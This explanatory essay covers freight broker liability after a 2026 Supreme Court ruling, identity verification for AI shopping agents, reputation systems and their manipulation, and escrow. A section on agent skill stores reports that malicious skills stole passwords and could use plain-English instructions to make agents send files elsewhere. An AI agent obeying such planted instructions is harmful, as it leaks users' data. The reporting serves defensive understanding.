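Montgomery sued the driver, the carrier and the broker, C.H. Robinson, and made two claims against the broker. The first was vicarious liability, which makes a firm answer for the wrongs of those acting under its control, even if the firm did nothing wrong. C.H. Robinson's contract weakened that claim because, according to Oyez's *Montgomery v. Caribe Transport II, LLC*, it made Caribe an independent contractor with exclusive control over its staff and work. The second claim was negligent hiring, meaning that the broker had been careless in choosing Caribe.

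C.H. Robinson's defense was preemption, the rule that a valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. In 1994 Congress deregulated trucking prices through the Federal Aviation Administration Authorization Act, which bars states from enforcing laws "related to a price, route, or service" of carriers. Congress extended this clause to brokers a year later. An exception preserves each state's authority to regulate safety "with respect to motor vehicles". Negligent hiring is a matter of state law, so C.H. Robinson argued that the clause barred the claim and the exception did not apply.

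A federal district court in Illinois agreed in January 2024, and the Seventh Circuit appeals court affirmed. *A review of Montgomery v Caribe Transport II, LLC et al* (Moghaddam, 2026) explains that the district court ruled on the pleadings, the written claims and answers that open a lawsuit, so the case ended before any jury heard how C.H. Robinson had picked Caribe.

On May 14, 2026, the Supreme Court unanimously reversed. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for the Court, assumed without deciding that the clause covered negligent-hiring claims, and considered only whether the safety exception applied to them. All parties accepted that state duties of care are part of a state's safety authority. The Court gave "with respect to" its ordinary meaning, "concerns", and federal law defines a motor vehicle to include trucks used on highways. A duty to choose carriers carefully concerns the trucks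 that will haul the goods, so the exception applies.

C.H. Robinson had objected that this reading would make the exception so broad that little of the rule would remain. The Court answered that many state laws affecting brokers have nothing to do with safety and remain barred. A harder objection was that a separate clause shields brokers on trips within a single state and has no safety exception, so a broker might face more liability for a load that crosses a state line than for one that doesn't. The Court accepted that this was odd, but thought it would be odder to say that a claim about choosing a dangerous trucking company did not concern trucks.

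### What Montgomery still has to prove

Justice Brett Kavanaugh, joined by Justice Samuel Alito, agreed with the decision but called the case close. He doubted that Congress, in a law about economic deregulation, had meant to leave brokers with no meaningful safety regulation while truckers remained open to lawsuits. He also set out limits, which Hanson Bridgett's *Supreme Court Unanimously Holds Negligent-Hiring Claims Against Freight Brokers Survive FAAAA Preemption* (2026) describes as a guide for brokers. Brokers that vet reasonably and hire reputable carriers "should be able to successfully defend against state tort suits". State law also normally requires proximate cause, a close enough link between the carelessness and the injury. If a carrier kept poor maintenance records but the truck was well maintained and crashed because of ice, the broker could argue that hiring that carrier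 did not cause the crash.

The Supreme Court returned the case to the Seventh Circuit, so nobody has yet found that C.H. Robinson was careless in hiring Caribe. Montgomery must show that C.H. Robinson owed a duty of care under state law, that it failed to act as a reasonable broker would have, and that this failure caused the injury. Colodny Fass' *Brokers After Montgomery* notes that a broker that documented its review of the carrier is in a much better position.

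What counts as reasonable will vary by state. Moghaddam cites *Hu v. XPO Logistics*, a recent California case in which an appeals court upheld judgment for a broker, relying on a strong presumption against such claims by employees of independent contractors.

The ruling may do little for victims of freight fraud. Two federal district court decisions in California, from 2023 and 2025, held that claims over stolen cargo do not concern motor vehicles and are therefore still barred. The Eleventh Circuit had reached a similar result in *Aspen American Insurance v. Landstar Ranger*, where a broker handed a load to a thief posing as one of its registered carriers. Moghaddam thinks it is too early to tell whether this reasoning will survive. If it does, the owner of stolen cargo may have to rely on whatever the broker promised in its contract, while a motorist injured by a badly chosen carrier can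 sue the broker for careless vetting. The ruling may not help a trucker cheated of a fee either, because that complaint is not about truck safety.

### The $604 million verdict and the brokers' objections

A July 2026 jury verdict in Dallas County, Texas, showed how much careless vetting might cost a broker. The broker, C.H. Robinson, had arranged a load carried by Lupus Superior, whose truck drove into stopped traffic on a Mississippi highway in March 2021 and killed three people in other vehicles. The jury found the broker, the carrier and the driver negligent and set damages at $604 million, with the largest share assigned to C.H. Robinson, according to Lockridge (2026), in *$604 Million Verdict Tests Broker Liability After Supreme Court Ruling*. The total equals about three-quarters of C.H. Robinson's 2025 operating income.

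The plaintiffs' lawyers said that regulators had flagged Lupus Superior for unsafe driving, and that the driver had told both companies he was too sick to continue. C.H. Robinson answered that the carrier had a satisfactory rating, and its chief executive, Dave Bozeman, added that it had federal authority and had hauled nearly 270 earlier loads, according to Transport Topics' *C.H. Robinson vows appeal of $604 million verdict*. On paper, this carrier looked better than Caribe. A judge has since confirmed the verdict, according to Law360's *Transpo Tracker*, and C.H. Robinson has said it will appeal.

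Brokers say they cannot carry this risk, and the Transportation Intermediaries Association called the burden "untenable". LaPara and Griffin (2026) reported in *A Landmark Supreme Court Ruling Is Upending How America Moves Its Goods* that insurance premiums were rising sharply for some brokers and that C.H. Robinson's shares had fallen nearly 30% since it disclosed the verdict. The company argued in Commercial Carrier Journal's *C.H. Robinson warns of 'soaring' transportation costs if record nuclear verdict stands* that shippers would eventually pay.

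Small truckers could also lose work. LaPara and Griffin found that brokers were shrinking their carrier networks, and the cost of reviewing each carrier explains why. If a documented review costs a broker $300 per carrier each year, a carrier that hauls 100 loads for the broker costs $3 a load to review. A one-truck carrier that hauls two loads costs $150 a load, nearly all of the $165 median margin, so the broker has a reason to drop it even if it drives safely.

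Closer supervision brings a different legal risk, because a broker that tracks drivers and tells them how to do their work looks more like their employer, which strengthens a vicarious liability claim. Commercial Carrier Journal's *Broker Liability Shifts After SCOTUS Ruling & $604M C.H. Robinson Verdict* (2026) describes the difficulty of overseeing carriers properly without controlling them. Careful vetting before the trip does not raise this problem, so the law may encourage brokers to vet carriers more thoroughly and supervise them less on the road.

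In June 2026 the brokers' association petitioned FMCSA for a uniform standard for vetting carriers. Under the proposed standard, a carrier would need registration, the required insurance and no official finding that it was unfit, according to FreightWaves' *TIA asking FMCSA for guidance on approved carriers post-Montgomery*. Such a rule would save small brokers much guesswork. It would also set a low bar, because a conditional rating is not a finding of unfitness and Caribe could have passed. Brokers that could avoid liability by confirming these three facts would have little reason to check anything else.

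The association also asked FMCSA to publish a list of high-risk carriers, which would be more informative. Commercial Carrier Journal's *Risky carriers list would be 'obituary' for unsafe trucking companies* warned that publication could close thousands of companies almost overnight. Closing unsafe companies might be the purpose of the list, but poor data could put some carriers on it by mistake. The Small Business in Transportation Coalition opposes the petition and says the brokers should go to Congress instead, Trucking Dive reports. An FMCSA official has said that the agency is not a "ratings agency". Until that changes, each broker must decide for itself how much checking is reasonable, and a jury may later disagree.

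### How an AI agent proves its identity to a shop

Online shops have the reverse of the shipper's problem, because they cannot identify the buyer. A shopping agent working for a real customer can look much like a bot that scrapes prices or tests stolen cards. Websites have traditionally sorted automated visitors by the software name they report and the internet address they come from, but a visitor can fake both.

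In October 2025 Visa launched the Trusted Agent Protocol, developed with Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for websites. Mastercard's equivalent is Agent Pay. Both build on Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard that lets software sign its web requests. Lohe and Allen explain how it works in *Securing agentic commerce*.

The agent's developer creates two linked keys, a private key that produces signatures and stays secret, and a public key that anyone can use to check those signatures. The developer registers the public key in a directory run by Visa or Mastercard. Whenever the agent requests a page from a shop, its software writes a short text containing the shop's web address, the page, the time, an expiry time, the name of the key, a one-time code called a nonce, and a tag indicating whether the agent is browsing or paying. The software signs this text with the private key and sends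 the signature with the request.

Cloudflare then runs seven checks on the shop's behalf:

1. It confirms that the request carries a signature.
2. It fetches the public key from the directory, unless it already has a copy.
3. It confirms that the request has not expired.
4. It looks for the nonce among those it has seen recently, and rejects a repeat.
5. It checks that the tag is valid for browsing or paying.
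6. It rebuilds the signed text from the request.
7. It uses the public key to test whether the signature matches the text.

In Lohe and Allen's example, the signature is valid for an hour. A criminal who copied the request could not resend it, because Cloudflare would recognize the nonce. The criminal also could not send it to another shop, because the signed text includes the original shop's address.

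A signature is better evidence of identity than an email or a phone call because it ties the caller to the entry in the directory, which the freight broker's records could not do. The remaining weak point is the private key, because a criminal who steals it passes all seven checks until somebody notices and removes the public key.

### What registration requires

The signature is only as informative as the directory behind it. Visa requires a company that runs AI agents to join its agent registry, complete its certification programs and meet its security requirements. An applicant supplies its legal name, website, city, country and contact email. It must also supply either a tax or business number, or details of its existing relationship with a bank that processes card payments. The company then moves through test, certification and live systems, and needs Visa's approval at each stage.

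Some agent developers deal with Visa through an "agent enabler", which can connect many smaller developers and manage their onboarding and certification. Visa still receives the developers' company details but relies on the enabler to gather them, so part of the vetting passes to another intermediary, which also has to satisfy its own customers.

Mastercard, too, registers and verifies agents before they can transact (Fourez, 2025, *Scaling agentic commerce with trust*). Each approved agent pays with a token that replaces the card number and shows everyone involved that an agent made the purchase. Shops can recognize these agents through a service such as Cloudflare without writing new code. In *The next generation of commerce*, American Express promises that only verified agents will transact on its network. As of spring 2026, it had published some technical specifications but was still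 developing those for registration.

### Who does the vetting for the user

Fourez writes that merchants worry about whether an agent is legitimate or a malicious bot, whether the customer authorized the purchase, and whether the agent followed instructions. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* also focuses on the merchant's concerns, and describes the merchant's main task as validating the agent's signature. The customer's concerns, such as whether the shop is genuine and whether the agent shops well, get much less attention.

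Users get some protection from tokens, which keep their card numbers away from unapproved software, and American Express plans spending controls and a public list of registered agents. The bank that processes a shop's payments also vets the shop before letting it accept cards, largely because the bank may have to fund refunds if the shop fails. A user's agent does not normally see what the bank found.

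Outside the card networks there may be no such bank. Suppose the Ohio food company's AI agent hires a carrier's AI agent to move the tomatoes. A signed request can assure the carrier that it comes from a registered agent. But the food company's agent still has to find out whether the carrier has trucks, insurance and a sound safety record, since no broker has checked. If the food company's agent also hires another AI agent to check the delivery papers, it may have only that agent's description of itself to judge it by. Anyone can list an agent under ERC-8004, a standard for registering AI agents on a blockchain, so a listing there does not replace vetting.

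### Malicious skills in agent stores

Users can also add skills to their agents. A skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with programs, that teaches an agent a new task. Visa publishes one for developers who connect to its payment systems, and they can install it with a single command or by copying a folder. The agent's software then reads a short description of the skill at startup and loads the rest whenever a task seems to match. The skill's publisher writes this description, and so determines when the agent will use the skill. Once loaded, the instructions can influence anything the user lets the agent do.

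ClawHub is a public store of skills for OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that became popular in early 2026. At the time, publishing there mainly required an account at least a week old on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. In early February the security company Koi Security examined all 2,857 skills in the store and reported that 341, or 12%, were malicious. It traced 335 of them to what appeared to be one campaign. These skills looked useful but told users to first install another program, which on Apple computers stole passwords and other data.

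Days later, another security company, Snyk, scanned 3,984 skills from ClawHub and a second store and confirmed malicious content in 76, or about 2%. Snyk's share may be lower than Koi's because its sample included another store and ClawHub had begun removing bad listings. Both figures count listings, not victims. If one campaign produced 335 of Koi's cases, the number of attackers may have been small, but that also suggests that one group could fill more than a tenth of a store where new identities cost almost nothing.

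OpenClaw responded by letting users report skills and by hiding any skill with more than three reports. It then arranged for VirusTotal, Google's malware-scanning service, to scan each skill. The store blocks skills the scan finds malicious, puts warnings on suspicious ones and rescans the rest daily. OpenClaw's maintainers cautioned that scanning would not catch everything. Scanners are good at recognizing malicious programs, but a skill can also do harm through plain English instructions, such as telling the agent to send a file somewhere. A skill can also direct the agent to material on another website, which its publisher can change after the scan.

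The scanning is a limited test of fitness and does not establish who the publisher is. A publisher that the store removes can return under a new account, and a user whose passwords are stolen has nobody obvious to sue.

### What a verified identity leaves open

Identity checks help most when the cheats are impostors. In the first section's model, one seller in five was dishonest, and a buyer who paid 100 for goods worth 120 lost 4 on average. Suppose half of the cheats use stolen names and a perfect identity check removes them. Now 80 of every 90 sellers are honest, so *q* rises from 0.8 to 0.89. The buyer gains nearly 7 on average, before the cost of the check, and the trade goes ahead. If all the cheats use their own names, the same check removes nobody and the buyer still loses 4.

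A registered AI agent may belong to a real company and still buy the wrong goods. Its developer can replace the AI model behind it without changing its signing key, so its signature would stay valid even if its behavior changed. Visa's certification tests whether a developer's connection to Visa's systems meets the company's requirements, not how well the agent shops.

Visa's list of onboarding details includes a tax number but no proof of capital or insurance. A small developer could complete the forms honestly and still have no money to compensate users after an expensive mistake. Freight brokers, by contrast, ask for an insurance certificate.

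Registration also does not make anyone liable for careless vetting. Montgomery's claim rests on a duty to take reasonable care when hiring a contractor for work that could physically injure people. An AI agent that orders the wrong laptop causes a financial loss, for which American courts often refuse to award damages in negligence. The agent is also hired by the user rather than the card network. To be compensated for poor vetting, the user would therefore probably need a contract in which the network promised it. American Express has announced plans to cover certain errors by registered agents, but this coverage would not depend on whether anyone was careless in registering them.

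## Reputation: making past conduct count

Vetting happens before a trade, so it cannot show how a seller will behave after taking the money. A reputation system gives the seller a reason to behave well, because later customers can see how it treated earlier ones. Online marketplaces have kept such records since the 1990s and have had to work to keep them accurate. Public registries now collect ratings of AI agents too, but no marketplace polices those ratings.

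### When a good name is worth keeping

Klein and Leffler's argument, that future profits keep a firm honest, also sets a limit on how tempting cheating can be. Suppose a seller makes a profit of π in every period in which customers trust it, and could make an extra gain of *g* by cheating once. The discount factor, δ, is the value today of a dollar next period. The future profits that a cheat gives up are worth δπ + δ²π and so on, which adds up to δπ/(1 − δ). The seller therefore stays honest as long as

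*g* ≤ δπ/(1 − δ).

With π = 5 and δ = 0.9, the limit is 45, so a gain of 40 is not worth taking. As before, this holds only if customers hear about cheating and a cheat cannot return under a new name. If customers hear about only half of all cheating, a cheat loses 22.5 on average instead of 45, and a gain of 40 becomes worth taking.

Reputation deters cheating even less when sellers can change names. Suppose a new identity costs *F* = 1 and customers treat newcomers like everyone else. The seller can take the 40, pay 1 for a new name and go on earning 5 a period. Because it keeps its future profits whether or not it cheats, it stays honest only if *g* is no more than *F*, and the limit on *g* falls from 45 to 1.

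Customers can raise the limit again by treating newcomers worse. If new sellers make no profit at first, a cheat who starts over has to go without profit again. Deterring a gain of 40 would take 20 periods without profit. Honest newcomers would also go without profit for that long, and some would not enter the market.

### The cost of cheap pseudonyms

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) calculates the loss from this distrust of newcomers. In its model, people meet at random in each period and either cooperate or cheat. Two cooperators get 1 each. When a cheat meets a cooperator, the cheat gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1. Two cheats get 0 each. A share α of the population leaves in each period, and newcomers replace them.

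If nobody can change names, players can punish whoever cheated in the previous period, and cooperation is nearly complete. If new names are free, a cheat can keep the gain and return as an apparent newcomer. Everybody could agree to stop cooperating as soon as anybody cheats, but then a single malicious player or typing mistake would end all cooperation.

A more robust arrangement imposes dues on newcomers, who tolerate being cheated by established players some of the time until they have a record. If a tenth of the population turns over in each period, established players must cheat in about 58% of their meetings with newcomers. A cheat who starts again as a newcomer then expects to lose about 1, which is what cheating another established player gained. With a turnover rate of α, the population loses α/(2 − α) of what full cooperation would bring, or about 5% in this example. Friedman and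 Resnick proved that no other arrangement does noticeably better in a large population where people occasionally make mistakes, if turnover is below 30%.

Early internet traders gave newcomers worse terms. An eBay seller might wait for a newcomer's check to clear but ship immediately to an established buyer. When people traded cards for the game Magic, the trader without a reputation sent their cards first.

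An entry fee would raise *F* directly, but it burdens poor players more than wealthy ones. In one of Friedman and Resnick's examples, poor players feel the whole fee and wealthy players feel a hundredth of it. If players stay for ten periods on average, membership is worth at most about 10 to a poor player. A fee would have to exceed 100 to deter wealthy cheats, and no poor player would pay that.

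Friedman and Resnick instead proposed an identifier that each person can get only once in each community. A certifier checks the applicant's identity, then signs the new name without seeing it, using a cryptographic technique called a blind signature. Other members learn that this is the holder's only certified name, but not who the holder is. A cheat could still come back under an ordinary name, but other members would distrust it. *Verified pseudonymity as governance technology* (Makridis, 2026) examines a similar approach for online communities, where people use throwaway accounts to evade bans. Somebody still has to check that each person applies only once, so this solution also needs a trusted intermediary.

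### What a name was worth on eBay

eBay's feedback system lets buyers rate sellers after each sale. Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006) tested its value in *The Value of Reputation on eBay*, a field experiment with an established postcard dealer. The dealer sold matched batches of vintage postcards, one under the usual name and the other under a new name with little history. Buyers were willing to pay more under the established name, and the difference was 8.1% of the selling price.

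That discount acts as an entry fee for newcomers. It is about $8 on a $100 sale, so a seller who kept one buyer's $100 and started again under a new name would lose that much in discounts after about 12 sales. In a second experiment, the researchers gave some of the new names one or two negative ratings, and buyers paid them no less than the others.

Bad ratings seem to matter more to sellers with a good record to lose. *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation* (Cabral and Hortaçsu, 2010) followed eBay sellers over time and found that after a seller's first negative rating, its weekly sales went from growing by 5% to shrinking by 8%. Later negative ratings arrived 25% faster and did much less harm. Sellers with poor records were more likely to leave eBay, and they collected more negative ratings than usual just before leaving. Some may have been exploiting a reputation they were about to abandon,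 as the simple model predicts. The study was observational, so some sellers could have lost sales because their service was getting worse rather than because of the rating.

In *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets*, Nosko and Tadelis (2015) found that the average eBay seller had 99.3% positive feedback and the median seller had 100%. Many unhappy buyers left no feedback, some because they feared that the seller would rate them badly in return. As early as 1998, eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar, was urging users to give negative feedback when a trade deserved it. In 2008 eBay stopped sellers from leaving negative feedback for buyers.

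Nosko and Tadelis also used unrated sales to judge sellers, dividing each seller's positive ratings by all of its sales. Suppose one seller has 60 positive ratings and no negative ones from 100 sales, while another has 80 positive and one negative from the same number. The first has a perfect public score and the second has 98.8%, but more of the second seller's buyers said they were satisfied. eBay then changed the search results for a random group of buyers to favor sellers who did well on this measure, and those buyers were more likely to buy on eBay again.

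Only eBay could do this, because only eBay knew how many sales had gone unrated. It also had a reason to, because buyers who had a bad experience with one seller often bought less from everyone on eBay, so a bad seller cost the marketplace future fees.

### Bought reviews

A marketplace also has to deal with ratings that sellers buy. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) tracks about 1,500 Amazon products whose sellers recruited reviewers in private Facebook groups, which the researchers joined. Sellers typically refunded the price in exchange for a five-star review. Average ratings and sales rose while sellers were buying reviews, but the gains faded within weeks after they stopped. The share of one-star reviews then rose, especially for newer products, which suggests that the fake reviews had led people to buy poor goods.

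Amazon deleted large numbers of these reviews, but often too late to prevent the sales. Since October 2024, a Federal Trade Commission rule has let the agency seek civil penalties from American businesses that knowingly buy or sell fake reviews.

Amazon's policing of reviews is imperfect, but the company knows which reviewers bought the product, can compare accounts, and can remove a review or ban a seller. Sellers' fees pay for this work, so every seller helps keep the record usable. Merchants at medieval fairs similarly relied on judges who kept track of who had cheated.

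### How ERC-8004 records an agent's reputation

An AI agent that hires another agent over an open network has no eBay behind it. ERC-8004 is an attempt to provide a record without one. It runs on blockchains, which are public ledgers that many computers maintain together, so no company decides who may register. It has operated on Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains, since January 29, 2026, and has three parts:

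- The Identity Registry gives each agent a number and a digital token that its owner can transfer. The token points to a registration file with the agent's name, description and contact addresses.
- The Reputation Registry stores ratings. A client submits a number, and can add tags for what it measures and a link to evidence, such as proof of payment. Clients can withdraw a rating, but the entry stays visible.
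- The Validation Registry is meant to hold the results of independent checks. A validator might redo the agent's work with its own money at stake, or supply a cryptographic proof that a particular program produced the result.

The rules in *ERC-8004* about who may rate an agent have become looser. In the first draft (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), an agent that accepted a task also authorized the client to rate it. This kept out strangers with a grudge, but an agent could still authorize accomplices. According to a later draft (Ethereum, *ERC-8004*), authorization "only partially mitigates spam". The version now in use has no such step, so anyone can rate an agent except its owner and the operators the owner has approved.

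The *ERC-8004* registry would publish rating data, and other services would compete to interpret it. The designers never meant the raw average to serve as a score. One contributor to the proposal's discussion thread argued that people would always combine many ratings and weight them by the reviewer's own reputation, which is easier to do off the blockchain.

### What the registries contained by May 2026

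For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every agent registration and rating on Ethereum and two cheaper blockchains, BNB Smart Chain and Base, up to May 13, 2026. They found 173,473 registered agents and about 155,000 ratings.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
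| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of submitting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Most registrations were placeholders. On Ethereum, 53% never pointed to a registration file, and 446 bulk transactions created nearly half of the agents. Some placeholders were legitimate, since platforms register identities in bulk and hand them out to users later. The 3% to 15% in the table may be too high, because the study counted the services that agents declared, whether or not those services responded.

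The ratings were hard to use even when honest. Reviewers put whatever they liked in the number field, including scores out of 5, scores out of 100 and revenue in dollars. Between 98.7% and 100% of the ratings, depending on the blockchain, had neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever sent the kind of payment that agents there commonly use.

A simple average is also easy to move. If an agent has *n* ratings averaging *m*, one new rating of (*n* + 1)*t* − *nm* brings the average to any target *t*. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000, well within the range the registry accepts, would have cut its average to zero.

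Capping ratings at 100 would stop this trick but would not prevent manipulation. An agent with ten ratings averaging 70 would need 20 perfect ones to reach 90, which would cost about five cents in total on Base. Most agents had so few ratings that one perfect rating was enough for the median agent. The median agent on Base had received about $0.70 in payments that the researchers could trace to it, 259 times the cost of that rating.

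In a Sybil attack, someone creates many false identities to manipulate a system that counts each one as a separate party. To look for such attacks, Xiong and colleagues traced the first money each reviewer's account received and flagged reviewers whose money came from the same source. A shared source doesn't prove an attack, since one company may honestly fund several accounts. But the largest groups also behaved like software, giving long lists of agents the same tags and similar scores.

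Removing the flagged ratings left most rated agents on BNB Smart Chain and Base with no ratings. Among agents that kept some, the flagged ratings had raised the median score by 11 points on Ethereum, lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain, and barely changed it on Base. Some of the activity therefore looks more like mass-produced filler than an effort to promote particular agents. The researchers did not establish that anyone lost money by relying on the scores.

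The registries have since grown more than tenfold, though the newer counts cover more blockchains. Around the end of November 2026, the data company ASPERN counted 2.36 million registrations. Ten addresses had written 34% of the 911,582 ratings it read, and 92% of rated agents had one rater. It tried to contact 2,088 of the servers that agents listed, and only 279 responded normally.

There is some evidence that the scores are not pure noise. OB-David's *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* analyzed Ethereum data up to June 9, 2026 and found that more active agents tended to have better adjusted reputations. The relationship was not strictly causal, and busy agents may also be better at collecting friendly ratings.

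### Proposed repairs

Xiong and colleagues recommended six changes to the standard:

1. A single test of whether an agent is live, so that directories can hide placeholders.
2. A list that defines the unit and permitted range for each tag, plus one standard tag for an overall rating.
3. A median or trimmed average in place of the simple average, with a limit on how much any one reviewer can contribute.
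4. A verifiable payment or task behind every rating, or at least a label for ratings that lack one.
5. A cost for rating that rises with its influence, such as a deposit that a dishonest reviewer would forfeit.
6. A standard filter that groups reviewers by funding source or proven identity and caps the influence of each group.

Some of these would help little on their own. A median resists outliers when an agent has many honest ratings, but if it has only one, a fake rating makes up half the record. Proof of payment doesn't stop an agent's owner from setting up a false customer, paying the agent and getting the money back. A fake review backed by a $20 sham sale costs the cheat $2 on a marketplace that charges a 10% commission, but only a tiny network fee on a blockchain.

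Grouping reviewers by the source of their money is more promising, but a determined cheat could fund each account separately. *AgentValve* (2026) instead limits what a group of false identities can gain in total. The limit depends on how much trust honest agents place in the group, so adding members or having them vouch for one another doesn't raise it. An honest newcomer that nobody knows would presumably start with very little trust, so it would still face something like Friedman and Resnick's dues.

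Services that score agents have begun to appear, as the designers expected. Helixa, for example, calculates its own score for agents on Base instead of using the registry's average. A service like this has to detect fake ratings, decide what counts as evidence and persuade users that it isn't taking bribes. It would do much of what eBay did, but without eBay's complete record of sales.

### When a better reputation makes cheating more tempting

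Even an accurate record may not deter an agent that can abandon its name. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent whose reputation consists of an average score and the depth of the record behind it, both of which bring in more business. In each period the agent can work honestly for a fee, or steal a share of the money customers have entrusted to it and continue with a damaged or empty record. Good work takes effort but improves future ratings.

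In the simple condition at the start of this section, *g* was a fixed sum. Here it grows with reputation, because customers trust a well-rated agent with more money. Honest income grows too, so whether a better reputation makes stealing more tempting depends on which grows faster. Gatta and colleagues derived an exact condition for reputations that change very slowly. Suppose an agent can steal a share θ of the money it handles, or earn a share *f* in fees by being honest. If the agent has no deposit at risk, a better reputation increases the temptation to steal when θ is greater than *f*/(1 − δ).

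In the paper's baseline example, an agent can steal $0.70 of each dollar of business it handles (θ = 0.7) and earns a $0.06 fee on that dollar (*f* = 0.06). If its discount factor δ is 0.95, the present and future fees on a steady dollar of business are worth $1.20 to it. That is more than it could steal, so a better reputation makes it more careful. If δ is 0.9, the fees are worth only $0.60, and a better reputation makes it more tempted to steal.

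Suppose the less patient agent could attract at most $10,000 of business per period. With the paper's baseline values, starting again under a new identity would cost it $500 and bring in $100 of business per period. The table compares honesty with a single theft followed by honest work under the new identity.

| Business per period | Value of staying honest | Value of stealing and starting again |
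|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $1,200 | $954 |
| $6,000 | $3,600 | $3,754 |

The agent stays honest while its business is small and steals once that business passes about $4,460 per period. A customer who picks the agent with the longest and best record might therefore choose the one with the most to gain by disappearing.

Gatta and colleagues found that theft is more attractive when an agent can keep its old name and much of its record than when it must start from nothing. Average ratings make it easy to keep a good record after a theft. If the agent with 1,552 ratings robbed one customer and received a zero, its average would fall only from 99.9 to about 99.8. Rating systems therefore need to count theft much more heavily than a late delivery.

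A deposit that an agent forfeits if it cheats can partly replace reputation. But the deposit ties up money the agent could use elsewhere, and in the model, agents with larger deposits put in less effort. Effort also falls as an agent's score rises, because the agent has less left to gain, and increases as its record gets longer.

The parameter values are illustrative, not measurements of real agents. The model also assumes that every theft damages the agent's record and that nobody can fake ratings. Neither assumption holds on today's registries, and both make honesty look more attractive than it would be there.

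### What counts as the same agent

A record of past conduct deters cheating if whoever profits from the cheating also suffers from the bad rating. It predicts performance if whatever did the earlier work will also do the next job. A trucker who owns one truck meets both conditions, because the same person gets the money and does the work. With an AI agent, the owner gets the money, while an AI model, its instructions and its tools do the work. The owner, model, instructions and tools can each change without the others.

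Under ERC-8004, an agent's owner can sell its token. The sale clears the payment address, but the ratings stay with the token. Someone can therefore buy a good reputation, just as cargo thieves buy old trucking companies with clean safety records. Under a proposed Ethereum standard for recording trust between named parties, whoever buys a name also inherits the trust that others placed in it, though short expiry dates limit the damage.

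The owner can also replace the model without changing the agent's identity, as with agents registered with Visa. An AI developer on the *ERC-8004* thread called this a big gap. Suppose an agent fails on 1% of its first 1,000 tasks, and its owner then switches to a cheaper model that fails on 10%. After 50 more tasks, the agent's overall failure rate is only about 1.4%.

If an agent's record were erased whenever its model changed, honest owners would have to start over as newcomers after each improvement, and might put off updates that fix security flaws. But if the record always carried over, owners could build a reputation with an expensive model and then switch to a cheap one. A reasonable compromise would be to show results separately for each version and give recent work more weight, but count a theft against the owner under every version and name.

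Some of the technical pieces exist in draft. Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents* describes a naming system whose example name includes a version number and the agent's internet domain. *Anonymous Credentials for Trustless Agents (ACTA)* proposes a way for an agent to prove that it runs an approved model without revealing other details. The proof would use a hash, a short code calculated from the model file that changes if the file does. But the hash would not change if the agent's instructions did, and an agent that rents its model from an AI company would probably need that company's help to produce the proof.

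Holding the owner responsible is harder, because the owner may be anonymous. In *Vint Cerf wants to give AI agents an identity*, Constantin (2026) reported in July that Cerf, one of the internet's designers, had joined a project to build a lasting form of identity that would show who is behind an agent. If it works, a bad rating could follow owners to their next agent.

For now, an agent's record doesn't follow it from one platform to another. In *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web*, Dey and Viradecha (2026) call it unresolved whether an agent created on one platform can prove its identity and reputation on another. The developer of *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* has one agent on three blockchains, with a separate identity and score on each and nothing on the blockchains to show that they belong to the same agent. An owner in that position could send customers to the identity with the best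 score.

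## Escrow: holding the money until the work is done

A good reputation may persuade a stranger to go first, but one side still has to. If the buyer pays first, the seller can keep the money and send nothing. If the seller delivers first, the buyer can refuse to pay. Escrow avoids both problems by holding the payment where neither side can take it until the work is done.

### Why two strangers cannot guarantee a fair trade

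Computer scientists call this the fair exchange problem. In *Fair Exchange*, Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner set three requirements for swapping two digital items fairly. If both sides are honest and still want the trade, each gets what it asked for. For an honest side, the exchange always ends in either success or cancellation. If one side cheats, the honest side loses nothing of value.

In 1980 the computer scientists Shimon Even and Yacov Yacobi proved that two parties who distrust each other cannot meet these requirements without a trusted third party. Pagnia and colleagues explain the proof, which works by contradiction. Suppose a fair procedure existed for swapping a buyer's digital cash for a seller's file through a series of messages. One message must be the first to give the buyer everything it needs to use the file. The seller distrusts the buyer, so it won't send that message until it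 has everything it needs to spend the cash. The seller can then keep the cash without sending the message, leaving the buyer without a usable file, so the procedure isn't fair.

The proof applies to items that are worthless until they arrive whole. Two strangers who can split a $100 job into ten instalments risk only $10 at a time, but a truck that stops halfway to Texas is no use to the customer. The proof also concerns guarantees, and people often trade without one, relying on courts or on the other side's wish to protect their reputation.

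The third party doesn't have to take part in every trade. *A fair protocol for signing contracts* describes a judge whom the two sides never need to call if both are honest. For goods and payments, such a judge must be able to repair a broken exchange, either by supplying the missing item or by taking back the one already sent. Pagnia and colleagues give card payments as an example of an item the third party can take back, and advise whoever holds such an item to send it first. If nobody can reverse the payment, a third party has to hold it until the work is done.

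### Deposit, performance, inspection, release

In the first section's model, a buyer paid 100 for goods worth 120 to it. Suppose that doing the work costs an honest seller 80. Escrow has four steps:

1. The buyer deposits 100 with the holder.
2. The seller confirms that the money is there and does the work.
3. Somebody compares the result with what the two sides agreed.
4. The holder pays the seller if the work passes and refunds the buyer if it doesn't.

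A seller who is paid in advance makes 100 by sending nothing and 20 by doing the work. Under escrow, the seller is paid only once the work is done, so a seller who sends nothing no longer profits. If one seller in five is dishonest, the buyer gains 0.8 × 20 = 16 on average before the holder's fee, instead of losing 4 by paying in advance.

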